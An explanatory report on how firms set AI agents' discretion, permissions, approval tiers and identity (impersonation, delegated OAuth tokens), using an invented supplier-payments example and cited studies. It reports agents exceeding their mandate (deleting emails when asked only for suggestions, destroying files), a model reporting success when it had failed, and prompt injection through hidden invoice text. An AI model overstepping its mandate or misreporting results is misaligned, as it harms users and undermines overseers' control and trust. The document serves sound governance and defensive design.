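# Permissions and accountability for AI agents that follow instructions or act under general guidance

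## The difference between following instructions and acting under guidance

Companies have begun to give office work to AI agents, which use language models to look up records, send email and make payments as well as write text. Some agents do what a user explicitly asks. Others receive a goal and some general guidance, and work out the steps themselves. The difference affects how much data and how many systems an agent needs access to, how people can supervise it, and who is accountable for its mistakes.

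In an invented example, a firm keeps files on 1,200 suppliers. One of its clerks is allowed to read 300 of those files and pay up to €5,000 per invoice. The clerk types "pay invoice 4711, €3,200". An agent opens the invoice, finds the supplier's bank details, enters the payment and confirms that it has done so. The clerk chose the supplier, the amount and when to pay.

The same firm could instead tell an agent to pay suppliers on time and take worthwhile discounts, without naming any invoice. The agent may spend €400,000 a month and needs a manager's approval for any payment above €10,000. It takes about 600 actions a day, such as reading incoming bills, comparing due dates, accepting or declining early-payment discounts, and querying amounts that look wrong. The agent can make a €9,000 payment before any person has looked at it, while the clerk who asked for invoice 4711 could not have made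 that payment.

The agent that pays invoice 4711 is an *instructed agent*. It carries out a specific request or follows a fixed procedure, with little room to choose. The agent that looks after the suppliers is a *guided agent*. It has a goal and general guidance, and decides what to do and when. An agent's *discretion*, which much of the literature calls autonomy, is how far it may decide how to act.

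### Permissions, mandates and approvals

No consensus exists on what counts as an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the common features as some independent planning, decision-making and action over multiple steps towards a goal the user has set. Agents act through *tools*, which connect the language model to other systems, for instance to read a supplier file, send an email or enter a payment. The model requests the use of a tool, ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step.

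Three more terms come from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent security research. A *permission* is a rule allowing one kind of operation on one kind of resource, such as reading supplier files. A *mandate* (Zhou and Zhang write "grant") is the authority that someone gives an agent for a task, with its limits and conditions. The guided agent's mandate consists of the goal, the monthly €400,000 and the €10,000 threshold. An *approval* is a person's explicit agreement to a particular action or plan, or to an extension of the mandate. If the guided agent proposes a payment of €12,000 and the finance manager agrees, the manager has approved that one payment and the mandate does not change.

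An agent's *action-space*, which is everything it can technically do with its tools and permissions, may be much wider than its mandate. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to look through an inbox and suggest which messages to archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. The deleted emails are promotions, and the user loses nothing important. The agent still exceeded its mandate, because the user had asked only for suggestions, even though its permissions allowed it to delete messages.

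To measure this kind of overstepping, Zhang and colleagues built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases, each of which left the unauthorised action technically possible. They ran four models in three agent programs, and the agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Every task put the agent under some pressure to overstep, so the figure is not a rate for everyday office work. Still, it shows that a deployer (the organisation that puts an agent to use) cannot assume the user agreed to an action just because the agent's permissions allowed it.

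### A difference of degree

Even a specific instruction such as "Pay invoice 4711, €3,200" leaves decisions to the agent. The invoice in the system may be for €3,250, the supplier may have two bank accounts on file, or someone may have paid half the bill last week. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives a similar example from ordinary computer use: "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." An agent can follow that instruction by moving a generated thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or by deleting it permanently. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that four coding agents given the same tidy-up request produced four different outcomes, and three of them destroyed an old settings file.

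In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of wording by writing 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 routine software operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release. The tools, the environment and the correct safe action stayed the same, while the versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how uniquely they identified its target, and whether they placed the operation on a contained system or on a shared one where a mistake would spread. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, by changing the wrong object, doing more than the task needed, or both. Vague targets contributed most to agents changing the wrong object, and signs that a mistake would be serious barely made agents more hesitant.

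Ji and colleagues had switched off the confirmation prompts that such agents can show before each action, and had made most of their instructions deliberately vague. Their results therefore apply to unsupervised agents with poor instructions. Vague wording is still a practical concern for the payments firm, because a clerk might think of both "Pay invoice 4711, €3,200" and "sort out that old bill from the printers" as plain instructions. The first names the operation, the object and the amount, while the second leaves all three open. Clear rules help, as Pochampally found in tests of three models on cases where a written policy settled the answer. The models decided correctly almost every time, with balanced accuracy between 97.3% and 100%.

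People disagree about what an instruction permits. Pochampally had three computer science students label pairs of scenarios that differed only in what the user had requested. In one pair, the agent proposes to move a meeting after the user has either asked it to do so or only asked it to review tomorrow's calendar conflicts. The students voted to let the agent act 80.6% of the time when the user had requested the action and 52.8% of the time when the user had not. In 8 of the 12 unrequested cases, the majority would still have let the agent act. The ten models that judged the same cases were far stricter. The sample of three students and twelve pairs is small, but it gives some reason to doubt that a deployer can rely on everyone reading the same limits into a short request.

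Guidance can be narrow. If a manager approves five invoices and lets an agent choose the order in which to pay them by Friday, the agent picks its own steps but has little to get wrong. By contrast, the instruction "Pay everything outstanding" could empty the account. Instructed and guided agents are two ends of a scale, and IMDA describes most enterprise deployments as hybrids that combine fixed rules with some autonomy.

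### Instructions, human involvement and action-space

When people call one agent more autonomous than another, they may mean that it has looser instructions, fewer people involved in its work, or access to more systems. A deployer can set each of these separately.

IMDA bases the distinction on two concepts, action-space and autonomy. Action-space depends on the tools an agent may use and its permissions for those tools. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent can decide how to act towards a goal, and it depends on the agent's instructions and the level of human involvement. An agent that follows a detailed standard operating procedure makes few decisions, while one that has to use its own judgment makes its own plan. At the highest level of human involvement, a person reviews every action. At lower levels, a person approves significant steps, approves only critical ones, or at most audits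 the work afterwards. The guided payments agent, with its €10,000 threshold, needs approval only at critical steps.

For action-space, IMDA looks at which systems the agent can reach (a sealed-off test environment, the company's own systems, or outside services) and whether it can change them or only read from them. An agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing has an especially large action-space because it can do whatever a person could do with that computer.

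IMDA's framework, in version 1.5 of May 2026, charts action-space against autonomy for a software engineering agent:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less discretion | Sees lists of files, needs approval to read a specific one, cannot write to files or use the web | Browses the web, reads and modifies files, but only with human approval at each step and/or by a fixed procedure |
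| More discretion | Searches and reads any file to diagnose problems, cannot write or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes independently |

The payments firm could fill the same chart. Suppose its IT department connects the instructed agent to the whole payment system and all 1,200 supplier files because that is the quickest to set up. The agent then has little discretion and a large action-space. If it misreads a request, or obeys an instruction a fraudster hid in an invoice (a *prompt injection*), the possible damage depends on what it can reach, even if its task is modest.

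An agent might study all open invoices and draft a payment plan but have no means of paying anything. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) presents this setup as viable even under strict compliance rules, because an agent that cannot alter official records has little opportunity to take a wrong action with serious consequences. The agent may still disclose what it has read, so the argument is stronger for mistaken changes than for leaks.

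The chart merges two settings that a deployer should keep apart. IMDA joins step-by-step approval and a fixed procedure with "and/or" in one cell, although they protect against different errors. A fixed procedure that runs overnight will pay a forged invoice if the forgery passes every check. A clerk who looks at each payment may catch the forgery, but may also start approving everything when the requests come too fast.

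### The five roles of the user

A widely used scale of human involvement comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed it to operate without user involvement, and they describe five levels by the role that remains for the user:

- Operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
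- Collaborator: the user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time.
- Consultant: the agent leads the planning and the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise.
- Approver: the user responds only when the agent hits an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs a yes to a consequential action.
- Observer: the user can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

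The clerk who tells the agent to pay invoice 4711 is roughly an operator. The finance manager whom the guided agent contacts only about payments above €10,000 is an approver.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They imagine two versions of an agent with the same model, tools and request, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. In the operator version, the user decides what to look for while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. In the observer version, the agent finds the literature, downloads the data, writes the analysis and delivers a finished report. High autonomy also doesn't require many tools. An agent that can use only a calculator might run all day without supervision, while an agent with many tools might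 stop to ask for feedback.

Some companies already allow AI agents to do less than they are capable of. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems at the oil company ExxonMobil. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this unsupervised, but the company keeps a person in charge of consequential repairs because a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other answers engineers' questions about oil wells. The company restricts it to advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down the well. The paper does not measure how many errors these limits prevented.

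A developer may not be able to set the level by design alone. An approver-level agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, and Feng and colleagues leave open how it can do so reliably. Zhang and colleagues tested agents that had the same tasks and could all contact the user at any time. Those running on Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user before finishing in 8.3% of runs, compared with 45.6% for those running on Claude Sonnet 5. If a design leaves the model to decide when to consult the user, the user's actual role will change with the model. A payment system avoids this weakness if it blocks any payment above €10,000 until a manager approves it.

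The user's role can also change within a single product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) applied the five levels to 30 prominent agent products and found that most operate across a range. On business platforms, the customer typically sets up an agent by hand, as an operator or collaborator. Once live, the same agent often starts whenever an email arrives or a database changes, and runs without human involvement. Anyone reviewing such an agent has to check how the customer has configured it, not just which product it is.

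### Why ordinary access control struggles

Access control is the part of a computer system that determines who may do what. It works well for conventional software, whose steps a programmer has fixed in code. For example, a payment program might read the due invoices, match each to an order and write a payment file. An administrator can read the code, list the operations and give the program exactly the permissions those operations need.

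An administrator grants permissions before the agent has chosen its steps. Zhou and Zhang point out that the agent may not learn which records it needs until it has seen its first results. It gets stuck if it has too few permissions, but generous permissions leave it with access that most of its tasks do not need. The mandate is also usually in ordinary language, and a permission table cannot represent a term like "worthwhile" discount the way it can a limit of €10,000.

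A related difficulty is that agents receive instructions and working material together, as text. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps an agent choose within its mandate from information that would widen it. A trusted company directory can supply the address of a recipient whom the user has already authorised. If a document contains a request to copy in somebody else, that would be a new disclosure, which the document has no authority to permit. In the payments firm, the agent may use an invoice to find out what the firm owes, but it should disregard a line on that invoice requesting other suppliers' bank details, even though it reads both in the same way.

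Approval can also change before an action takes effect. The agent may queue a payment on Monday that goes out on Wednesday, after the manager has withdrawn approval. Checking for approval only on Monday would miss the withdrawal.

The choice of plan also determines how much access a task needs. To judge whether a discount is worthwhile, the guided agent could compare the invoice terms with the firm's cash balance, or it could send all 1,200 supplier files to an outside analysis service. If both plans give a good enough answer, an administrator who grants exactly the permissions that the outside analysis requires has still granted too much. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to search the adequate plans for a plan π whose required permissions A(π) lie within the permissions G that the current mandate provides, or A(π) ⊆ G. If it finds none, it can ask for a specific extension, accept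 a reduced result or seek clarification.

### Access, oversight and responsibility

The firm deploying the agent must first decide what the agent may access. If the agent follows the clerk's instructions, the firm can start from the clerk's own limits of 300 files and €5,000 per invoice. When the agent acts under general guidance, no clerk directs each action, so the firm must decide how much access the goal justifies and whether the agent should use a person's access rights or have its own account.

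Oversight is also harder when an agent acts under guidance. The clerk knows what should happen to invoice 4711 and can check that it did, but nobody knows in advance what each of an agent's 600 actions a day should be. Someone has to decide which actions should wait for a person's approval and find a way to notice a bad one among the rest.

Responsibility is also harder to assign when an agent acts under guidance. In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, an error by an agent that acts only on explicit request affects only that request, and the requester can correct it. When people set only the goal and the constraints, failures more often come from the design or the specification. If a guided agent pays the same bill twice, the cause may be the wording of the goal, a missing check in the payment system or a fault in the product, and the firm has to work out who was responsible for each.

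## Deciding how much discretion a task should get

Paying suppliers involves several kinds of action, including reading invoices, sending money and updating records. A mistake in one can do far more harm than a mistake in another, so a single level of discretion for the whole job will be too loose for some actions or too tight for others. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) describes an agent that removes phishing emails from staff mailboxes. The agent can read every mailbox without changing anything, but one wrong deletion may permanently remove a legitimate message. Zeltser therefore sets discretion separately for each kind of action.

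A deployer can make the decision in four steps:

1. List every kind of action the agent could take, including those its tools allow but the task rarely needs.
2. For each action, ask how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it every time.
3. Decide whether the agent may take the action alone, may take it only after approval, or may not take it at all.
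4. Write the decision down, with the name of the person who answers for it, the events that would reopen it and a date on which it expires.

The questions in step 2 come from Dayos, an automation company in Singapore that used them to sort its own IT support requests. The record in step 4 follows Zeltser.

An agent can act without approval if its mistakes would do little harm and be easy to undo, as long as somebody checks a sample of its work later. If an action could do serious harm or would be hard to undo, it should wait for approval, provided the reviewer has the time and information to judge it. If no reviewer could judge the action, requiring approval adds delay but little safety, so a person or ordinary software should handle it instead.

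More discretion may also call for a more senior decision-maker. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026), a draft scheme from the head of the Cloud Security Alliance, suggests that a business owner could sign off on an agent that needs approval for every action, with yearly reviews. For an agent that people only monitor, an executive would have to accept the risk in writing, and reviews might be weekly.

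### What makes a mistake costly or likely

IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact (how much harm a failure would do) and likelihood (how probable the failure is), and lists factors for each.

| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| *Impact* | | |
| Tolerance of error | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
| Sensitive data | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data, above all if it stores them between sessions |
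| Reach into outside systems | Uses internal or sealed-off tools | Sends data to other companies' services |
| Scope of actions | Reads data, with a few set tools | Changes data, or operates a whole computer |
| Reversibility | Schedules meetings | Emails people outside the organisation |
| *Likelihood* | | |
| Discretion | Follows a set procedure | Selects every step itself |
| Task complexity | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a nuanced data-sharing policy |
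| Exposure to outside content | Reads a knowledge base that trusted staff maintain | Reads the open web |
| Outside provider | The organisation built the agent and can inspect it | A vendor runs it and discloses little |
| System complexity | One agent works through a sequence | Several agents decide together and hand work to each other |

Outside systems appear under both headings because an agent that can send data out can do more damage, and one that takes in outside content is more likely to encounter a prompt injection.

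Discretion makes a mistake more likely because the agent has more chances to choose wrongly and testers can predict less of what it will do. The size of the loss depends on the action. If €3,200 goes to the wrong supplier, the firm loses €3,200 whether a clerk specified the invoice or the agent chose it. A stricter procedure therefore makes mistakes rarer but leaves the worst possible mistake as bad as before. To reduce the worst case, the firm has to take away a tool, lower a limit or make the action easier to undo.

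The two are not fully independent. A guided agent that misreads a discount rule may repeat the error across dozens of invoices before anyone notices. Volume matters too, because an agent that takes 600 actions a day with an error rate of one in a thousand would make about three errors in a five-day week. IMDA gives no weights for its factors, so two careful people could score the same task differently.

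### When a fixed workflow is enough

Some tasks do not need an agent. IMDA advises that deterministic workflows, in which software follows the same programmed steps every time, suit some uses better. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, suggests also asking whether a repetitive process is worth keeping.

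A fixed workflow is the better choice when the steps are known in advance, the inputs arrive in a standard form and a rule determines the right answer. For example, the firm pays its office rent by standing order because the amount and date are the same each month. An agent could do this too, but it would cost more to run and test, and it might one day do something different. Text hidden in an invoice could also trick an agent into paying somebody else, a risk that a standing order avoids because it doesn't read invoices.

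An agent becomes useful when the inputs vary too much for a programmer to anticipate. For example, a supplier may dispute part of a bill in a long email, and the right reply may depend on the contract, two delivery notes and an earlier phone call. Even then, the firm can have the agent read the correspondence and propose a corrected amount, while ordinary software makes the payment.

The cyber security agencies set a much lower limit on risk than many deployers do, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, this excludes an agent that handles bank details and moves money. IMDA is more permissive. Its case studies include an agent that runs a company's monthly payroll, within a payment ceiling that the human resources director sets before each run.

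### How three companies set their levels

In IMDA's framework, Dayos, Bank of Singapore and the pharmaceutical company MSD describe how they limit their agents. The companies supplied these accounts themselves, and none reports how often its agents made mistakes.

Dayos replaced its IT help-desk software with an agent that reads every incoming support ticket. Before the launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket for severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human oversight, and sorted the types into tiers.

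| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution, adjusts it until the user confirms, and closes the ticket without an engineer |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, corrections to links between systems, failed connections | Checks logs and connected systems, identifies the probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything happens |
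| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Software releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing; people do the work |

Tier 1 depends on biweekly audits, in which a designated reviewer checks a cross-section of the agent's records. For each action, the agent records how it classified the ticket and how confident it was. Dayos reasons that errors in this tier do no lasting damage because staff can reverse every action.

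That reasoning is weaker for access requests than for password resets or status inquiries. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but cannot undo what the user read or copied in the meantime. The user who confirms the agent's proposal also requested the access, and has little reason to object to getting too much. A deployer should therefore ask whether it can reverse the consequences of an action as well as the setting the agent changed.

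Other companies give agents some of the work that Dayos keeps in Tier 3. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on VentureBeat's surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% of respondents either let some changes reach live systems after automated tests alone or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect who answered, but other companies clearly share Dayos's caution.

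Bank of Singapore, the private banking arm of OCBC, now uses agents to help its staff write memos that explain where a client's wealth came from, and gives the agents the same low level of discretion throughout the job. The agents extract figures from tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then draft the memo. A predefined workflow triggers each task, so the agents cannot start work on their own. People check the results after the agents have assessed the financial documents, and again before anyone relies on the memo.

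The agents' own actions would look harmless by the Dayos criteria, because a draft is easy to correct. But the bank's caution makes sense, because a wrong memo could lead it to accept money that it should have questioned. Staff still have to review every memo, so the bank saves much less time on checking than on drafting.

MSD, which has 75,000 employees, uses five levels of agency to decide how much scrutiny a proposed agent needs before it goes live. The levels take into account what the agent may do, its permissions, the data it uses and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels get a lightweight review. Those in the middle go through the company's established AI impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go on to its enterprise architecture reviewers, with testing where appropriate. MSD is also building software that checks agents against company policy while they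 run, and it will not enable the highest levels until that software is in place.

A small payments firm could copy the Dayos tiers almost directly. It has little use for MSD's review routes, which suit a company with many proposed agents and few reviewers.

### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers think there is a level of discretion that no agent should have. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank agents by how much the language model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses between set paths; at the third, it chooses a tool and its inputs; and at the fourth, it also decides whether to continue and which step comes next. At the fifth level, the only one they call fully autonomous, the model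 writes and runs new code beyond any constraints people set in advance.

Their reason is that human control weakens at that point. At the first four levels, developers decide which functions exist, so they can stop an agent from contacting outsiders by not giving it a function for that. An agent that writes its own code can create a route the developers didn't anticipate, so their safeguards no longer cover everything it can do. Steps that are safe individually may also combine into something harmful. People tend to trust a system that is usually right, which leaves them less prepared for its errors.

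Mitchell and colleagues examined how 14 values, such as privacy, safety and efficiency, fare as agents gain autonomy. Some benefits grow, because an agent that needs less guidance can help with more tasks. But they found no clear benefit that requires giving up human control entirely. They also cited a 1980 incident in which American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations, but people averted war by comparing several warning systems and recognising the false alarm.

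Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control even over the systems that others want to make fully autonomous. Supporters of full autonomy hope it will help explain human intelligence, compensate for human error or lead to systems that solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues draw on earlier research, product descriptions and news reports, and give no measured failure rates. Their analysis gives good grounds for keeping an agent inside limits that people set, but a firm cannot use it to decide whether the right limit is €5,000 or €10,000.

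The guided payments agent is one level below the kind they oppose, as long as it can use only the tools the firm has provided. If the firm also let it write and run its own programs against the bank's payment system without restriction, it would reach the top level, however modest its goal. Reavis agrees that companies should not use fully autonomous agents today, and doubts whether any agent should handle financial transactions while people only watch for anomalies.

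People can stay in control of an agent without approving every step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that human review is often impractical because decisions come too quickly, and that reviewers tend to trust AI systems too much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers of its coding agent stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check stopped 89%. Anthropic, which sells the product, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If reviewers approve nearly everything without reading it, an agent with firm limits and no approvals may be safer than one that constantly asks permission.

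Two of the researchers who oppose full autonomy have since made a similar point in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). The paper argues that constant supervision wears down the attention and skill it requires. One of its remedies is to specify what an agent may do without approval, so that people can save their judgment for the decisions that need it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where to put that boundary and whether software can enforce it.

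Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested such a boundary in a business application. The model can only propose actions from a published list. Software checks the user's permissions and the details of each request before the application carries it out, and sensitive actions wait for confirmation. The system completed 23 of 25 trial tasks with no unsafe actions, and the other two failed without causing damage. With some of the safety layers switched off, it completed only 17. The checks helped because they returned specific error messages, such as one about a missing field, that the model could act on. Without these messages, the model retried blindly or reported success when it had failed.

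Sohail and Haider tested their own system, in only 25 trials. Their most useful result for a payments firm is that ordinary checks missed one kind of mistake. Twice, the less restricted AI changed the wrong record, and the application accepted the change because the user had permission to make it and the request was correctly formatted. Similarly, a payment to the wrong supplier, when two have similar names, would pass an amount limit. The bounded system deals with this by asking the user which record they mean.

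### Tiers for the supplier payments

The payments firm can now sort the guided agent's main actions.

| Action | Likely harm from a mistake | Can the firm undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice and match it to an order | A wrong match, which later checks may catch | Yes | Agent acts alone; staff audit a sample |
| Pay a known supplier up to €10,000, into the account on file | A duplicate payment or an overpayment | Usually, through a refund or a credit on the next invoice | Agent acts alone; staff audit a sample |
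| Pay a known supplier more than €10,000 | The same, but larger | Usually, but the firm may be short of cash meanwhile | A manager approves each payment |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Later payments go to a stranger | Rarely, once the money has gone | A person makes the change after calling the supplier on a number already on file |

IMDA gives payments as an example of an irreversible action that should need approval, and a bank transfer is hard to recall. The firm can be more relaxed about small payments to known suppliers, because a supplier that expects more orders has good reason to return an overpayment. A first payment to a new supplier lacks that protection, so a manager should approve it.

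The firm has to score a change of bank details by the payments that follow from it. The change itself moves no money, so a quick scoring might group it with routine record updates. Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier writes that the supplier has changed banks, and the agent updates the file. The next five invoices are for €9,000 each. The agent pays them all into the new account without requesting approval, because each payment is below €10,000 and goes to the account on file, and the firm loses €45,000. The firm should also give the agent no tool for editing bank details, since an instruction not to edit them could fail.

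The instructed agent needs a slightly different list. When the clerk types "pay invoice 4711, €3,200", the clerk has already chosen the payment, so a second approval would add little. A mistaken change of bank details would be as costly as before, and the clerk may have believed the same forged letter. A person therefore still calls the supplier and makes that change, even if the clerk asks the agent to do it.

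The firm also has to check that its reviewers can keep up. Spending one minute on each of the guided agent's 600 daily actions would take ten hours. If 30% of the actions needed approval, the share of tickets in Dayos's middle tier, reviewing those 180 requests would take three hours a day. A manager with other duties is unlikely to do that carefully for long, so the firm should keep the approval tier much smaller.

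### Signs that a tier is wrong

When an agent has too much discretion, people end up correcting its work. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) suggests recording, for each autonomy level, how much work people have to redo and how many defects get past the checks. Osmani also asks how quickly the people in charge would learn that the agent was wrong. If a supplier phones about a duplicate payment before the firm's own audit finds it, the audit is too slow or not thorough enough for an action the agent takes alone.

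Too little discretion is harder to recognise. Managers may approve every request within seconds, which IMDA regards as a possible sign of rubber-stamping or fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi say that review times should rise with the complexity of the agent's work. If a manager spends as long on a simple €11,000 invoice as on a disputed €60,000 one, they have probably stopped reading the requests.

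If a manager approves every payment an agent requests, the agent may always be right, or the manager may be missing errors. To find out which, a second person can recheck a sample of approved payments without seeing the first decision. If the sample contains no errors, the firm may be able to raise the threshold above which payments need approval. If it contains errors, the manager is missing them, and the firm should send fewer requests or give the manager better information before it considers giving the agent more freedom.

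Sometimes a tier is too broad. The agent may handle nearly all payments to known suppliers correctly and make most of its errors with the few suppliers that have two bank accounts on file. Requiring approval for every payment would waste the manager's time, so it is better to move only those suppliers to the approval tier.

Osmani recommends reviewing the last ten tasks and asking whether each should get the same level of discretion next time. This is a good way to notice habits, but it will usually miss rare errors. If one task in a thousand contains an error, ten tasks will contain none about 99% of the time.

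The firm should also reconsider its tiers when something changes, even if nothing has gone wrong. For example, it should do so when it adopts a new model, since Zhang and colleagues found that some models consult the user far less often than others on the same tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise evaluating an agent continuously and extending or rolling back its scope based on the results. Reavis raises the possibility of automating part of this, so that an agent that normally acts alone would need approval for every action as soon as an anomaly appears.

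## Choosing whose identity and access rights the agent uses

When an agent tries to open a supplier file or make a payment, the system that holds the file or the money decides whether to allow it based on whose account the request comes from. The firm can let the agent log in as the clerk, act for the clerk under a separate name, use an account that several programs share, or use an account of its own.

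| Option | Identity the target system receives | Who appears in its log | When no user is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's login (*impersonation*) | The user | The user | Access continues in the user's name for as long as the login works |
| *Delegated access* | The user, and the agent acting for that user | Both | Access ends when the agent's token expires, unless the firm lets the agent renew it |
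| Shared service account | An account that several agents or programs use | The shared account | Access continues |
| *Own identity* | One particular agent | The agent | Access continues |

### Logging in as the user

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it the clerk's username and password. Because the login is the same, the payment system gives the agent all of the clerk's rights. The agent can read all 300 files and pay any invoice up to €5,000, even if the clerk only wanted it to look up a due date. If it pays the wrong supplier, the log shows a payment by the clerk, who has no easy way to prove that the agent made it.

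*Back to the Future*, a post by staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this kind of password sharing as a common way to connect agents at home and at work. Running an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's account has a similar effect, because the agent gets the employee's broad access and acts in their name. The post's main objection is that nobody can then establish who carried out a transaction, which matters especially for payments and health records.

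An agent can impersonate a user even when its access is more limited than a shared password would give. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for exchanging access credentials, defines impersonation as the case where the receiving system cannot tell the agent from the user. This can be true even if the agent's access expires after an hour or works only once. Such limits reduce the possible damage, but the log still shows only the user.

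Banks in the United States faced this problem in 2026, when customers began giving their banking passwords to personal AI agents. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced on 13 October that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them. A spokesperson said the bank stops any third-party agent that it detects using a customer's credentials. The bank therefore bars agents from impersonating customers, but it still supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, which connect apps to bank accounts.

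Other banks have taken similar steps. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who say that Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, and reports that Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. According to these sources, many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions in an account. One executive's bank struggles to distinguish an authorised agent from one that broke in. Mills gives no count of incidents or losses, and Morgan Stanley says it has not observed rogue agents accessing its platforms. The difficulty is plausible, though, because the bank receives the same username and password from both kinds of agent.

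Most banks already allow agents read-only access or are moving towards it, according to Mills. Hong reports that the German bank Scalable Capital also lets customers use assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to analyse portfolios and place trades, but customers have to approve the trades and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money.

A bank can block only the agents it detects. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, points out that some agents operate a web browser as a person would. These agents bypass the controls that companies place on connections between programs, and a website can hardly distinguish their clicks from the user's. Meta, which launched a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, is working with the company Sierra on a partial solution. Their protocol would let a personal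 agent identify itself to a business and show that it has the customer's permission.

### Delegated access

With delegated access, the agent acts for a named user but keeps a separate identity. The usual technology is OAuth, a standard that lets an app use someone's account without learning the password. The app receives a *token*, a digital pass that records what it may do and for how long. When the clerk asks the agent to pay invoice 4711, the process under RFC 8693 could work like this:

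1. The clerk logs in and agrees that the agent may read the invoice and enter the payment. The firm's login service issues a token that represents the clerk.
2. The agent logs in with its own credentials and gets a token that represents the agent.
3. The agent sends both tokens to the firm's authorisation server, which issues access rights, and requests a token for the payment system.
4. The server checks both tokens against the firm's policy and issues a new, short-lived token that identifies both the clerk and the agent.
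5. The agent sends this token to the payment system with its request. The payment system checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for it, and then checks whether the clerk and the agent both have the right to make this payment.

The new token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "clerk@firm.example",
  "act": { "sub": "payments-agent" },
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "scope": "invoice:read payment:create",
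  "exp": 1796462100
}
```

The standard calls each of these fields a *claim*. The "sub" claim, short for subject, identifies the clerk, whose authority the agent is using. The "act" claim, short for actor, identifies the agent. The other three specify which system should accept the token, which operations it permits, and when it expires, in seconds since the start of 1970.

A product that supports OAuth does not necessarily work this way. In RFC 8693 the agent's own token is optional, and without it the server can issue only an impersonation token, which identifies the clerk alone. Even if the agent sends both tokens, the server may be set up to leave the agent out of the token it issues. An older payment system might read "sub" and ignore "act". The firm can test for this by removing a right from the agent but not from the clerk, and checking that the payment system refuses the agent's request.

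Short-lived tokens work when a clerk is waiting for the result, but some jobs take much longer. South gives the example of an agent that sets up a new employee over days or weeks by ordering hardware, creating a staff record and enrolling the person in benefits. A token tied to someone's login session would expire long before the agent finished.

RFC 8693 allows the agent to receive a *refresh token*, which it can use to get new access tokens when the clerk is absent. This lets the agent continue working, but it may also keep using the clerk's authority after the reason for it has gone. Exchanging one token for another creates no lasting link between them, so cancelling the clerk's token does not automatically cancel the agent's. If the clerk leaves the firm at noon, the agent may be able to act in the clerk's name until its own token expires.

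The agent can also contact the user when it needs further authority. South describes a standard for sending the request to the user's phone while the agent does other work.

### Shared service accounts

A service account belongs to software instead of a person, so an agent can use it at any hour. If several agents share an account, each one gets every right that any of them needs. Suppose the firm has one agent that matches invoices, another that pays them and a third that writes monthly reports, all using an account called "finance-automation". The reporting agent can then make payments, although its work never requires it to.

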